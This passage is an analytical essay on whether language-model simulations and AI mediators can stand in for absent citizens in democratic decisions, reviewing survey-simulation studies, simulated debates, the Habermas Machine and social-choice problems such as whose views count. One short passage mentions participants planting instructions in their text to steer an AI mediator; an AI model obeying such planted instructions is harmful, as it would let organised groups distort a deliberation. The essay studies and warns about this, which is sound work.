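Models predict a person's answers better when they have much more information about that person. The best-known example is Park and co-authors' *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024). According to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), the researchers interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, gave each interview to a language model, and had the model answer a long survey as that person. The simulated people scored 85%, compared with about 70% for those built from demographic traits alone.

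The 85% is the model's accuracy divided by the rate at which participants repeated their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later. The researchers made this adjustment because people don't always answer the same way twice. If a person repeats 80% of her answers and the model matches 68% of her answers, the model scores 68/80, or 85%. People often misread the figure, as IPS Commons did when it described 85% as the accuracy of the responses.

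This is impressive, and it shows that a person's own words predict their answers much better than a list of traits. It is less helpful for people who never take part, since each of these participants sat through a two-hour interview. A government that could interview everybody for that long could ask them for their verdict directly. The interviews would be most useful for the many small questions that nobody has time to answer, which is also where Leike wanted to use his simulated citizens. Kumagae and Kaneko report the Park team's own caveat that a simulation can predict individual answers well and still misrepresent how attitudes correlate across the whole sample.

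*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports good results for a system that runs on a laptop and that its developers built without interviewing anyone. The system got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographic traits. Always predicting no difference would have scored 50%. On new questions from survey families it had seen before, the system's average error was about 4.5 percentage points.

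That is a tenth of GPT-4o's error when it played individual Americans, though the questions and methods differ too much for a direct comparison. In the same test, predicting the national result for every group produced an average error of only 5.6 points. So most of the system's accuracy came from questions on which groups hardly differ, and information about groups reduced the average error by about one point. An average like this is weak evidence of how well the system predicts a minority whose opinion is far from the national one.

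General-purpose models are also catching up with specialised systems. In another part of the test, which used new questions, Claude Opus 5.5 had an average error of 3.3 points after seeing a few examples, compared with 4.7 for the specialised system. Claude's improvement on GPT-4o's poor results is a good reason not to treat older models' failures as permanent. But Claude may have read published results from similar surveys, and no such results would be available for an option that nobody has asked about yet.

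### A weight error against a content error

The earlier example can show how accurate a predictor needs to be. The minority makes up 30% of the population, and 90% of its members support the option, compared with 35% of the majority. In the real process, members of the minority take part at half the majority's rate, so for every 70 participants from the majority there are 15 from the minority instead of 30. Suppose the predictor gives everyone equal weight and is exactly right about the majority, but flattening leads it to put the minority's support at 75%.

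| | Minority's share of the count | Minority's support | Total support | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's actual views | 30% | 90% | 51.5% | Approve |
| Real process | 17.6% | 90% | 44.7% | Refuse |
| Predictor | 30% | 75% | 47.0% | Refuse |

The real process gives the groups the wrong weights, while the predictor gets the minority's opinions wrong. The predictor comes closer to the truth but still gets the verdict wrong, as a rough proxy could in the life-extension vote. To get the verdict right, it would have to put the minority above 85%, so its estimate must be less than 5 points too low.

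An even smaller error about the majority would reverse the verdict. If the minority's support is correctly predicted at 90%, underestimating the majority's support by a little over 2 points is enough. Claude's average error in the European test was larger, at 3.3 points, and that test used ordinary survey questions.

On a less close question, where the public supported the option by 65% to 35%, errors of this size wouldn't change the verdict, and the real process might well get it right too. A predictor could therefore be useful for identifying the questions on which unequal participation might have changed the result. It would be much less reliable for deciding them, because they are the close ones.

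### Correcting predictions with real answers

Simulation results can look just like poll results. Axios, an American news outlet, once cited "findings" about public trust in doctors and nurses from the start-up Aaru. According to IPS Commons, they came from computer simulations rather than answers from real people. A better approach is to ask a random sample of real people and use their answers to correct the simulation.

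Statisticians call one version of this *prediction-powered inference*. Krsteski and colleagues (2026), in *Valid survey simulations with limited human data*, write about it for simulated surveys under the name of rectification. It has three steps:

1. Predict an answer for every member of the group and take the average.
2. Ask a random sample of the group, and subtract each person's predicted answer from their real one.
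3. Add the average of those differences to the average from step 1.

Suppose that a different predictor puts the minority's support at only 60%. A pollster then asks 200 randomly chosen members, and 88% of them support the option. The model had predicted 61% for these same 200 people. The predictions were therefore 27 points too low on average, and the corrected estimate is:

60 + (88 − 61) = 87%

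The estimate is a point lower than the 88% in the sample because the model's predictions were slightly higher for the sample than for the whole group. This suggests that the sample included a few too many likely supporters. With the minority at 87% and the majority still at 35%, estimated total support is 0.3 × 87 + 0.7 × 35, or 50.6%. That is close to the true 51.5% and gives the right verdict.

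But a different sample of 200 would have given a slightly different answer. In this sample, 176 people supported the option and the model had predicted 122. Even if the model's only mistakes were marking 54 supporters as opponents, the margin of error for the minority would be about 6 points either way. The minority counts for 30% of the total, so total support could plausibly be from 48.8% to 52.4%. The correction has removed a large error, but the pollster still can't tell whether the public would approve. The pollster would need to ask about 1,900 people to bring the margin below the 2 points that separate 87% from 85%.

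In this case the pollster would do better to ignore the model, because its many mistakes about individuals add noise. The 200 real answers alone give 88%, with a margin of about 4.5 points. If the model had been wrong about only 10 of the 200 people, using it would have given a margin of about 3 points, as good as a plain survey of well over 400 people. So accuracy about individuals matters for this method even when the pollster only wants a total. Statisticians can also give poor predictions less weight, and in the worst case use the survey alone.

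The sample must also be made up of real people. Sean Westwood, who studies government at Dartmouth, told Mother Jones that at least 4% of the responses in his recent experiment on a major survey platform didn't come from humans. A pollster who corrects a simulation with answers from other language models may confirm the simulation's mistakes. Pew avoids fake respondents by recruiting people through randomly chosen home addresses, which costs more.

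The method fails most seriously when the survey sample misses the same people the process excluded. Suppose a fifth of the minority never answers surveys, perhaps because they distrust officials or don't speak the language. Support is 60% among these people and 87% among the rest of the minority. The group's true support is then 0.8 × 87 + 0.2 × 60, or 81.6%, and total support is 49.0%, so the public would refuse. But the pollster, hearing only from those who answer, would again report 87% for the group and conclude that the public approves, unless the model already accounted for how the missing fifth differed.

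A larger sample would narrow the margin of error, but the estimate would still be wrong. Weighting the answers by age or education would help only if members who don't answer thought like those of the same age and education who do, and the citizens' assemblies showed how that assumption can fail. To detect the error, the pollster would need answers from at least some of the people who normally give none. That might take interviewers who speak their language, repeated visits, or help from organisations they trust.

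## Trials in which AI deliberates or speaks for absent people

Simulating a survey means predicting answers that people may already have. Under Leike's plan, simulated citizens would also have to debate a new question and change their minds as real people would. Researchers have begun to test this by comparing simulated debates with surveys and with a real deliberative poll. Others have added AI systems to discussions among real people, who can ignore or correct the systems' output.

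### Simulated Koreans before any discussion

Jang and colleagues had language models answer survey questions as 640 invented Koreans, balanced by sex, age, education and region, each with a short life story. The eight questions came from two national surveys, and each offered a choice between two policies. The answers from their main model, GPT-6-sol, differed from those of real demographic groups by an average of 29 percentage points, and no group's average error was below 21 points. All the simulated Koreans wanted the government to promote flexible work for parents rather than raise parental leave pay, compared with 61% of real ones.

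The simulation missed the level of support and also failed to show reliably which groups were more supportive than others. In 110 comparisons between two groups, it matched the direction of the real difference 49 times, reversed it 51 times and showed no difference 10 times, which is about as well as a coin toss would have done. It did worse in the 39 comparisons where the real groups differed by more than five points, matching the direction in 14 and reversing it in 19.

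Adding life stories did not reduce the model's error. Its average error per question was 41 points with no description of a person, 30 when it was given a person's sex, age, education and region, and 31 when it was also given the life story. This is consistent with the good results that Park's team got from two-hour interviews, because those interviews were with the people whose answers the model had to predict, while an invented life story contains no new evidence about anyone's opinions.

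### Debates in which nobody hears anyone else

The researchers then put the simulated Koreans in groups of six, with three on each side of a question. In each of three rounds, every member spoke once after reading everything said so far. Each member privately chose a side again before the debate and after every round.

Between 35% and 50% of the agents in these debates changed sides, and on six of the seven questions that the researchers could test this way, the even split turned into a clear majority. To find out whether the agents were responding to one another, Jang and colleagues ran the same groups again as "sealed monologues", in which each agent saw only its own earlier speeches. Across the six models, agents changed sides in 41% to 50% of cases in the debates and 39% to 44% in the monologues. In five of the models, the average result for a group of six differed by less than half an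 agent between debates and monologues.

The other speakers had some effect. Each group's final position differed more between debate and monologue than between two runs of the same monologue, especially on the one question that divided the simulated Koreans fairly evenly. But adding a single line to the prompt that reminded agents of the side they had first chosen had a much larger effect. It reduced the share who changed sides from 48% to zero in GPT-6-sol, and from between 40% and 49% to between 1% and 15% in the other models.

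People can also change their minds by thinking alone, and nobody ran the sealed monologue on real Koreans, so the control can't show that humans would have behaved differently. It does show that a simulated change of mind is poor evidence of persuasion. The transcript of a well-mannered discussion is also poor evidence. When two other AI models scored the discussions for quality, groups in which nobody changed sides did at least as well as the others on giving reasons, showing respect and replying to others.

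### The Shin-Kori reactors

The closest test of Leike's proposal used the 2017 deliberative poll on whether South Korea should finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organisers had published the records of their first survey, so Jang and colleagues could build 498 agents from real respondents, chosen to match the panel's mix of age, sex and initial opinion. The agents read a short summary of each side's case and then debated in 83 groups of six.

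The table gives the percentage in favour of resuming construction, among those who chose a side:

| | Before information | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 |
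| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 |

The real panel favoured resuming construction, but all six simulations ended with a majority against it. The researchers had given the simulation the right mix of people, so this was a content error. Using the panel's first survey as the forecast, on the assumption that discussion would change nothing, would have been 2.2 points off, while the best simulated debate was 10.1 points off.

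When the researchers asked directly what the panel had recommended, all six models correctly answered that it had recommended resuming, but they produced a different result when playing citizens. Giving the reactors a fictional name, to hide which poll it was, brought no model more than two points closer to the real figure.

Although the panel's line is almost flat, the share of members who were undecided fell from 35.8% at the start to 3.3% by the end. A simulation could therefore match the final percentage and still be wrong about most of what happened to the members. Jang and colleagues couldn't compare individual changes of mind, because the organisers never released the later records.

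The agents did much better at ranking groups by their support. Where two groups of real respondents had differed by more than five points in the first survey, the agents put them in the right order in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons, depending on the model. Unlike the invented Koreans, these agents were given a party affiliation, which probably helped on an issue as partisan as nuclear power. But the models' estimates of each group's support were still off by an average of 10 to 32 points. A politician might find such a simulation useful for learning which groups to worry about, but not for counting votes.

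The researchers also told each agent which side its real counterpart had first taken. With five of the six models, a small majority of agents then ended up in favor of resuming, mostly because the agents repeated the side they had been given, and those answers can be counted without a simulation.

This may not be the best that AI can do. The models had their reasoning modes switched off, and the only details each agent had about its person were age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents read two summaries of about 340 Korean characters each, whereas the real panel spent three days together with study materials, expert presentations, question sessions and moderators. The summaries may account for much of the failure, since reading them reduced support for construction in five of the six models, while support in the real panel rose slightly after it received its materials. For GPT-6-sol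 and Claude-Haiku-5.5, most of the final error was present before the discussion began. But after the summaries, GPT-6-luna and Qwen-3.8-flash still had clear majorities for resuming construction, and lost them during the discussion.

The agents also did not treat one another as members of a panel are supposed to. The researchers showed them the same opposing argument with different labels. With no label, 74.5% of the GPT-6-sol agents switched to the side it supported. That share fell to 18.1% when the argument was labeled as another participant's and rose to 92.6% when it was labeled as the agent's own previous speech.

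### Whether simulated deliberation differs in kind

A more capable model with better records might fix some of these errors. But Maurice Flechtner argues in *The Deliberative Deficit* that simulated deliberation differs from the real thing "not in fidelity but in kind". If he is right, today's simulations are not early versions of a good one.

His evidence comes from 1,980 runs with groups of five agents, on 12 topics that real citizens' assemblies had discussed. The main measure is the Deliberative Reason Index. Participants rate a list of statements about the issue and rank some policies. For each pair of participants, the researcher calculates how closely their ratings correlate and how closely their rankings correlate, and then takes the difference between the two. The index for the group is:

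1 − 2 × (average difference across all pairs)

Suppose two people's ratings have a correlation of 0.6 but their policy rankings have a correlation of only 0.2. The difference is 0.4 and the index is 0.2. If discussion raises the correlation of their rankings to 0.5, the index rises to 0.8. Two people who disagree about everything can also score well if they disagree about the policies as much as about the reasons. So a group scores well by connecting its reasons with its conclusions, whether or not it reaches agreement.

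The simulated groups' discussions were about as good as people's, scoring 2.94 on a four-point quality scale against 2.98 for a real deliberative poll. Even with detailed instructions on how to deliberate, their index rose by only 0.029, compared with 0.099 in the human assemblies. The largest gain was on a question about a bridge in the Australian city of Fremantle. The index fell on Swiss healthcare reform and on begging in the Swedish city of Uppsala, where the dispute is more about values. A decision about life extension seems closer to those two questions than to the one about the bridge.

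The groups of agents also began with about a third of the spread of opinion found among people. During discussion, the spread shrank a little among people and grew very slightly among the agents.

Much of this is a difference of degree. In the main experiment, the five agents had identical instructions and no particular person to represent, so much disagreement would have been surprising. A group that starts with nearly the same opinions also has little room to converge. Flechtner cites a study by Kreia Umbelino and Veri that gave the same kind of questionnaire to 54 models individually. The models scored lower than people on average, but 31 of them did about as well as people.

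A follow-up test with invented viewpoints is better evidence for his claim. It sorted real assembly members' ratings into five clusters and gave each agent in a group the outlook of one cluster. This raised the spread of opinion well above the human level, but the index did not improve. In human assemblies, people's policy rankings had converged more than their ratings of the reasons, whereas among the agents only the ratings converged. The agents seemed to adjust their reasons to fit their conclusions.

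But that test covered only 60 discussions, three topics and two models. Its prompt also instructed each agent to adopt its viewpoint "consistently" in the survey and the discussion, which may have discouraged it from changing its preferred policy. Some clusters contained a single assembly member, whose outlook got one of the five seats. Flechtner also leaves open whether other training or prompts could make models deliberate better, which is hard to reconcile with a difference in kind.

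A simulation meant only to predict a decision need not reproduce the deliberation behind it, just as a forecaster can predict an election without campaigning in it. Leike's test was whether a simulated mini-public reaches the same decision as a real one, however it gets there. But how it gets there affects how far anyone should trust it on a new question. If agents drift towards a model's usual opinion, as the sealed monologues suggest, they could match a real panel on ten questions where most people share that opinion and fail on an eleventh where most people don't.

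### Raising a missing argument

Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated debates to find arguments rather than to represent a population. Their agents were fairly good at producing reasons. Agents gave an average of 2.3 distinct reasons in their first speech and 4.1 by the end, and about three quarters gave reasons for both sides.

Suggesting arguments that absent people might make is much easier than predicting their votes. Suppose nobody who cares for a disabled relative comes to the hearing on the life-extension treatment, and a model lists ten points that carers might raise. Nine are useless, but the tenth is that parents might have to care for a disabled child for fifty more years, with no plan for who pays. The list is still useful, because officials can judge that point on its merits or phone a carers' association about it. If the same model had predicted ten carers' votes and got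 nine wrong, its count would have been worthless. A good argument deserves attention even if only one person in a thousand would make it, but a count has to get that person's vote right too.

The Empty Chair tool that Fulay and Roy tested transcribes a live discussion and invents three people whom the decision would affect but who are not in the room. For each person, it writes a biography, some disagreements with the discussion and a list of what the discussion has missed. The researchers tried it with 19 students at a three-day assembly on making their university greener. The students had volunteered, and most already cared about the subject. In groups of four or five, they spent half an hour drafting questions for a panel of experts, and another half hour reading and discussing what the tool had produced.

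Delegates rated the tool highest for starting discussion about missing perspectives and lowest for the questions it wrote, which some found too general. Most of those questions didn't make the final list. But several of the invented people owned small businesses, and two groups later asked the experts how the university's plans would affect businesses like theirs. One student said that Tony, a business owner, cared about climate change but couldn't afford to act on it.

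Tony was not a real person, and Fulay and Roy didn't ask any local business owners or university staff whether the tool had portrayed them well. They also had no comparison group, so a list of missing people on a whiteboard or an ordinary role-playing exercise might have worked as well. After the first day, students reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them, but they had also taken part in other discussions that day.

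One delegate warned that the tool could become "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices", and suggested that it list missing points without inventing people to make them. That suggestion seems right for most purposes. Delegates found the biographies vivid, but an invented person makes it easier to forget that nobody has consulted the group. The absent people in this case were also unusually easy to find, since the university employed facilities staff and the assembly could have invited one of them.

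### Agents that act while their users are away

On HABERMOLT, a platform built by Low and colleagues, users can tell their AI representative to join a discussion, and it first interviews them about the topic. It can also join on its own, relying on its memory of them. Only the second method saves users much time.

The researchers used cosine similarity to measure how similar the opinions in each discussion were. This method turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists, with 1 meaning the closest possible match. Opinions that agents wrote by themselves averaged 0.745, and opinions written after a topic interview averaged 0.649. In the worst case, 36 of 54 opinions in one discussion opened with the same words.

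Agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, produced opinions just as similar to one another (0.747). Agents with more stored text about their users wrote, if anything, slightly more similar opinions. The agents seem to have flattened the differences between their users, even though each agent had information about an identifiable person.

The comparison has weaknesses. It used 766 opinions from agents acting alone but only 33 from topic interviews, and users who sit through an interview may have more distinctive views to begin with. The measure also picks up wording, so two people who disagree could get a high score because the same model wrote for both. Similar opinions may also be accurate, since people who join such a platform may really agree. Low and colleagues didn't ask users for their opinion on a topic after their agents had written one, which would have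 tested directly whether the two matched.

Users could have supplied some of that evidence by correcting their agents, but of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the platform, only 8 had ever revised an opinion. The others may have been satisfied, or they may never have read what their agents wrote. An agent whose user never checks it is hardly different from a simulated respondent, except that the user agreed to be represented. A correction changes what the agent writes in future but not what it has already written in other discussions, so users of the most active agents have the most to check.

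### Digital twins in Brazil

A Brazilian experiment compared predictions of people's choices with their actual choices. During the 2022 presidential election, a website called Brazucracia showed volunteers pairs of proposals from the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro, and asked which they preferred. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, used 8,719 of these choices by 267 people to build digital twins, which are models that predict an individual's preferences. He trained each model on half of the participants and tested it on the other half, giving it only facts about them such as age, education and political leaning.

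The best model predicted 77% of choices correctly. It usually did better than simply assuming that left-wing people always choose Lula's proposals and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. The models also did better than chance when both proposals came from the same candidate and party loyalty could not predict the choice.

The AI predictions were more accurate for left-wing participants than for conservatives and centrists, and for people with a college education than for people without one. This held even when the training data had equal numbers from each group, so a shortage of examples was not the only cause. A predictor with this bias would work best for educated people, who need it least because they are already more likely to accept invitations to citizens' assemblies.

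Gudiño-Rosero took a random 5% of the 267 participants, about 13 people, and ranked the proposals by how often each won. This ranking explained about 30% of the variation in the full group's ranking. Adding predictions for about 50 more participants raised the figure to about 75%. With a sample of 25%, the predictions added only 7 to 10 percentage points.

Predictions helped most where there was very little real data. The experiment did not test whether they would help with groups that rarely take part, because the target was the opinion of these 267 volunteers and the 13 were drawn at random from them. People who had never heard of the website, or didn't care to use it, were not among the volunteers. The experiment also compared the predictions only with making no correction, and a standard statistical model might have filled the gaps just as well.

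The measure can also give inaccurate predictions a perfect score. If three proposals won 30%, 50% and 70% of their contests and a model predicted 40%, 50% and 60%, the model would explain 100% of the variation despite halving the gaps between the proposals. This does no harm if a government only wants to know which proposal is most popular, but it would matter if the law required 65% support.

These models are now old, and before training they always picked whichever proposal came first. Newer ones would probably do better, as they have on surveys, but they would need the same kind of test on people who hadn't volunteered.

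### A mediator that predicts its own participants

The Habermas Machine also contains a predictor, but it predicts the preferences of people who are taking part. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* explains how it works:

1. Each member of a small group writes down an opinion.
2. A language model drafts many statements that the group might accept.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, based on that member's opinion.
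4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks the best drafts.
5. The members rank those drafts themselves and criticise the winner. The system then revises it, and they vote again.

A wrong prediction does little harm here, because a member who dislikes the system's statement can say so. In experiments with groups of up to five, participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators, and their groups ended up less divided. The first statements weighted minority opinions in proportion to how many people held them, and the revised statements gave those opinions somewhat more weight.

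Flechtner objects that a popular statement doesn't prove that anyone understood anyone else. The participants never spoke to one another, and the AI may only have produced wording that everybody could tolerate. This is a fair criticism of the quality of the deliberation, but the participants at least read the wording and voted for it, which nobody in a simulated panel has done.

Reaching more people is harder. The developers suggest splitting 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in two further stages. They haven't shown that this works, and it could drop minority views. Suppose 100 of the residents share an objection and the organisers seat one of them at each table. If every table's statement leaves out the objection, it won't reach the later stages, even though a tenth of the residents hold it. Seating the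 objectors together at ten tables would get it into those tables' statements. The machine's tendency to give minorities extra weight might help, but nobody knows whether it holds in larger groups.

An AI mediator also gives participants a new way to cheat. Gudiño-Rosero studied attacks in which participants put instructions in their text to push the AI towards one side or suppress another's opinion. Organised groups are the most likely to learn how to do this, so a tool meant to make discussion fairer could give them another advantage unless its builders guard against such attacks.

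### Who would join, and who would be misled

In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), Jungherr and Rauchfleisch report a survey experiment on about 1,850 Germans. They told some that AI would carry out tasks such as moderating a discussion, and others that humans would. Those told that AI would do this were less willing to join and expected a worse discussion. The effect was weaker among people who already thought AI was good for society and stronger among those who thought it was risky.

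This question was about an imagined event, and people may feel differently after trying it. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments preferred the AI's statements, but they had already agreed to take part in an online study. If the German result holds in practice, an AI mediator could bring in people who lack time for a long meeting but put off people who distrust AI. An organiser who compared only age, sex and education would miss the second group, just as assemblies miss people who feel their efforts make no difference.

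A simulation doesn't have this problem, because nobody has to join it. But readers can mistake its results for the answers of real people, as they could when Axios cited Aaru's figures in 2026 without at first labelling them as simulated. If officials published a predicted verdict of "disabled people" or "renters" without that label, members of those groups might reasonably think that someone had asked other members and not them.

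Lists of arguments are less likely to mislead in this way, as long as they don't come with numbers. If a tool invents three absent people and two of them own small businesses, a careless reader could conclude that most absent people are worried about business.

### What each trial can show

The trials measured different things, so a good result in one says little about another.

| Trial | What it can show | What it leaves untested |
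|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues | Whether simulated groups match a survey and a panel's overall result | Whether agents with much richer records would do better |
| *The Deliberative Deficit* | Whether opinions change in the same pattern as in an assembly | Whether the simulation would reach the same decision |
| Fulay and Roy | Whether participants take up points from invented people | Whether the real absent people would make those points |
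| Low and colleagues | How alike the agents' opinions are, and how often users correct them | Whether users would have said the same |
| Gudiño-Rosero | Whether predictions match choices that volunteers made | Whether they match the choices of people who didn't volunteer |
| *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* | Whether participants endorse a statement | Whether anyone else would |

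The trials checked the models only against answers from people who had responded to a survey or taken part in some other way. None sought out people whom a real process had missed and compared their views with a model's account of them.

That test would be fairly cheap to run for arguments. A researcher could interview 50 renters who had never been to a housing meeting, write down every distinct reason they gave for or against a project, and compare the list with one a model had produced beforehand. If the renters gave 20 reasons and the model's list of 30 included 15 of them, the model would have predicted 75% of the renters' reasons. The researcher could then show the renters the model's other 15 and ask whether they agreed with any. Some would probably be good points that the renters hadn't thought of, and others would be things that only an outsider would expect a renter to say.

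## The choices that remain with whoever builds the predictor

Suppose a model passed that test with renters, and every other test anyone could devise, and could state exactly what any living person would say about the life-extension treatment. Its builder would still have to tell it whose verdicts to predict, what to ask, how much extra knowledge and reflection to assume people have, how to combine their answers, and who could overturn the result. These are instructions to the model, so improving its accuracy doesn't supply them.

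Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, sorts most of these choices into standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find out each person's view) and aggregation (how to combine the views). He suspects that some AI designers like the idea of following society's values because it seems to spare them from thinking about ethics, and he argues that it can't. They can't leave the choices to the AI either, because they would first have to tell it whose views to consult, much as men had to vote to give American women the vote. Designers may also make these choices without noticing. Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik write in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that attempts to align AI with human values often combine different people's values implicitly or indirectly.

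### Whose verdicts count

The argument over coherent extrapolated volition, the plan for a very powerful AI to do what an idealised humanity would want, shows how hard it is to decide whose wishes should count. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, wrote that the programmers did not deserve a bigger vote than anyone else, but somebody has to decide who is included in "anyone else".

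A later account of the plan, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, counts everyone now alive, including young children and tribes that have never heard of AI, but not animals or the dead. If animals deserve a say, idealised humans would realise this and give them one, whereas a mistake built in at the start could be permanent. Everyone alive is also a simple group for rival factions to agree on. Living people, unlike the dead, can also protest or withdraw their support if the programmers leave them out.

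That last reason is uncomfortable. Burke complained that Irish candidates ignored Catholics because the candidates had nothing to fear from them. Arbital also counts living people who have no power, partly because they will be present in the future that the AI shapes, but it leaves out people born in 2100, who will be present too.

In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret doubts that the people who are counted would look after everyone who isn't. He imagines a version of ambitious value learning that counts only men. Idealised men might treat women as equals, but nobody should take that chance when they could count women too. Moret thinks the same applies to animals and to any future digital minds that can suffer. His all-male version resembles James Mill's argument for denying women the vote, except that Mill relied on actual men rather than idealised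 ones.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom considered starting with living adults and letting their idealised wishes decide whether to include anyone else. But he similarly worried that if the AI acted only where people broadly agreed, as Yudkowsky first proposed, some ungenerous insiders could stop it from protecting outsiders.

Life extension raises the more ordinary problem of whether to include children. Baum says about a quarter of humanity is under 15. He thinks leaving children out may not matter much as long as their parents count, since parents invest heavily in their children's success. That argument is less convincing for life extension, because the treatment would let parents keep their jobs and houses for another fifty years while their children waited.

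Counting each living person once is also only one option. A reader's comment on Arbital's page lists others that somebody might defend, including weighting people by their present influence and giving equal weight to everyone who has ever lived. The commenter adds that equal votes would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved, so they are an odd way to avoid conflict among them.

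### What to ask

Once the builder has chosen a population, the model needs a question. Suppose the public splits into three equal groups, which rank three policies on the treatment like this:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants people to be free to choose | Private sale | Public funding | Ban |
| Wants equal access | Public funding | Ban | Private sale |
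| Opposes the treatment | Ban | Private sale | Public funding |

The people who want equal access would rather nobody had the treatment than only the rich, and the treatment's opponents would hate to pay for it through their taxes. Two of the three groups prefer private sale to public funding, two prefer public funding to a ban, and two prefer a ban to private sale, so each policy loses to one of the others.

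The order of the questions then decides the result. If the builder first compares private sale with public funding, then compares the winner with a ban, the ban wins. Starting with public funding and the ban makes private sale the winner, and starting with private sale and the ban makes public funding the winner. Baum gives a bare version of this pattern, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Better prediction wouldn't remove the pattern, because the predictions in the table are already perfect.

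A person can also hold conflicting views. Baum's example is an environmentalist who drives fast. An AI that watched her drive would learn that she likes speed, while one that asked her would learn that she thinks people should save energy. Someone might likewise say that nobody needs to live to 140, then book a life-extending treatment once it became legal. A perfect predictor would forecast both what people say and what they do, and its builder would have to decide which to count as their verdict.

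The choice of method can greatly affect the result. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses, in which the rates ranged from −6% (caring more about the future than the present) to infinity (not caring about the future at all). He attributes much of that range to differences in the researchers' methods.

### How much to improve people's opinions

In Yudkowsky's simplest case, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box B seems to respect his wishes. If a verdict on life extension rested on a plain mistake about the treatment's side effects, a builder could correct it in the same way.

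Yudkowsky then considers much larger corrections, which he sorts by how hard it would be to explain the result to the actual person:

- At short distance, the person would readily agree once somebody explained it.
- At medium distance, they would agree only after extended education and argument.
- At long distance, they would find the result incomprehensible.

Even a perfect predictor could give different verdicts depending on how much deliberation it assumed. It might predict that 55% of people would approve of the treatment today, 48% after a weekend of discussion and 70% after ten years of study. All three figures could be right, so the builder would still have to choose how much deliberation to assume.

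Yudkowsky thinks people who act for others should usually stay close to what those others actually want. If Fred hears the argument and still disagrees, no politician should overrule him and claim to be following his wishes. Yudkowsky would let a superintelligent AI move further from people's present wishes, but he would trust highly idealised versions of people to forbid things more readily than to demand them. This is still open to dispute, because refusing the treatment denies it to people who want it, while allowing it lets the world change in ways that others want to prevent.

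Baum doubts that more reflection reliably gives people better values. The philosopher David Benatar thought carefully about procreation and concluded that it is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out. Few people start with that opinion. Benatar may be unusual, but a builder who stops the reflection because it is leading towards Benatar's conclusion is using their own ethics to decide how much reflection is enough.

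The builder must also decide whether the AI should imagine people reflecting alone or together. Yudkowsky wants it to imagine them growing up further together, partly because he thinks social life encourages niceness. Baum replies that groups suffer from groupthink and favour their own members, and that solitary people produced much of the best moral philosophy. For a group, someone would still have to choose the mix of men and women and the decision rule, and both affected how much women spoke in experiments by Karpowitz and colleagues.

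### When the majority and the sum of intensities disagree

Suppose the predictor is right about every one of 100 living people, including how strongly they feel. Of these, 55 mildly favour the treatment, at +1 each, and 45 strongly oppose it, at −2 each. A majority vote approves the treatment by 55 to 45. Adding up the intensities gives the opposite result:

55 × 1 + 45 × (−2) = −35

When Yudkowsky first described his plan, he leaned towards counting how strongly people hold their preferences. He wrote that a minor, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might be outweighed by a strong, clear preference of 10%. If preferences were simply added up, the smaller group would have to care more than six times as much per person. By the end of the same essay he was less sure of this rule, and he feared that building in compromise from the start would make it too hard for humanity to change the rules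 later.

Adding intensities requires a common unit, which prediction may not provide. The model could predict how much money each person would pay to get their way, but rich people can pay more. It could instead predict how many evenings each person would spend campaigning, but retired people have more free time. In the example, the sum turns negative once an opponent's objection counts more than about 1.22 times as much as a supporter's preference, so a small change in the unit could reverse the verdict.

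Some people also refuse to trade off some of their values at all. Baum points out that two such people might hold opposing views with infinite strength, and that capping the strength of their views misrepresents both.

Now give a vote to 300 future people as well:

| Future people in favour | Total votes in favour, out of 400 | Total support | Majority verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 235 | 58.75% | Approve |
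| 45% | 190 | 47.5% | Refuse |

No living person has changed their mind, but the verdict depends on whether support among future people is above or below about 48.3%. Nobody can check that level of support, and it may not even be a single number, since the decision affects who will be born. If the builder instead added up how strongly people feel, and future supporters and opponents felt as strongly as living ones, support among future people would have to exceed about 71%.

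The builder could also give future people's votes less weight. If 45% of future people are in favour, the treatment wins a majority as long as each of their votes counts for less than a third of a living person's. The number 300 is also arbitrary. Baum notes that future generations could vastly outnumber the living, so with equal votes, living people's opinions might hardly matter.

### Why a minority can lose every time

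The 45 opponents might be on the winning side next time, but a minority that always disagrees with the majority will lose every majority vote, however carefully a system counts it. If 30% of a country disagrees with the other 70% on 100 questions, closing a participation gap might raise the minority's share of the votes from 10% to 30%, but it would still lose all 100.

Researchers have already built a system that raises this problem, using data from the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad and colleagues, 2018) analyzed about 40 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors generally preferred to spare the young rather than the old, but this preference was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan, Taiwan and Indonesia. A single worldwide average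 would hide that difference.

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2018), Noothigattu and colleagues used the choices of 1.3 million visitors to build a system that could answer new dilemmas:

1. Collect each person's choices between pairs of outcomes.
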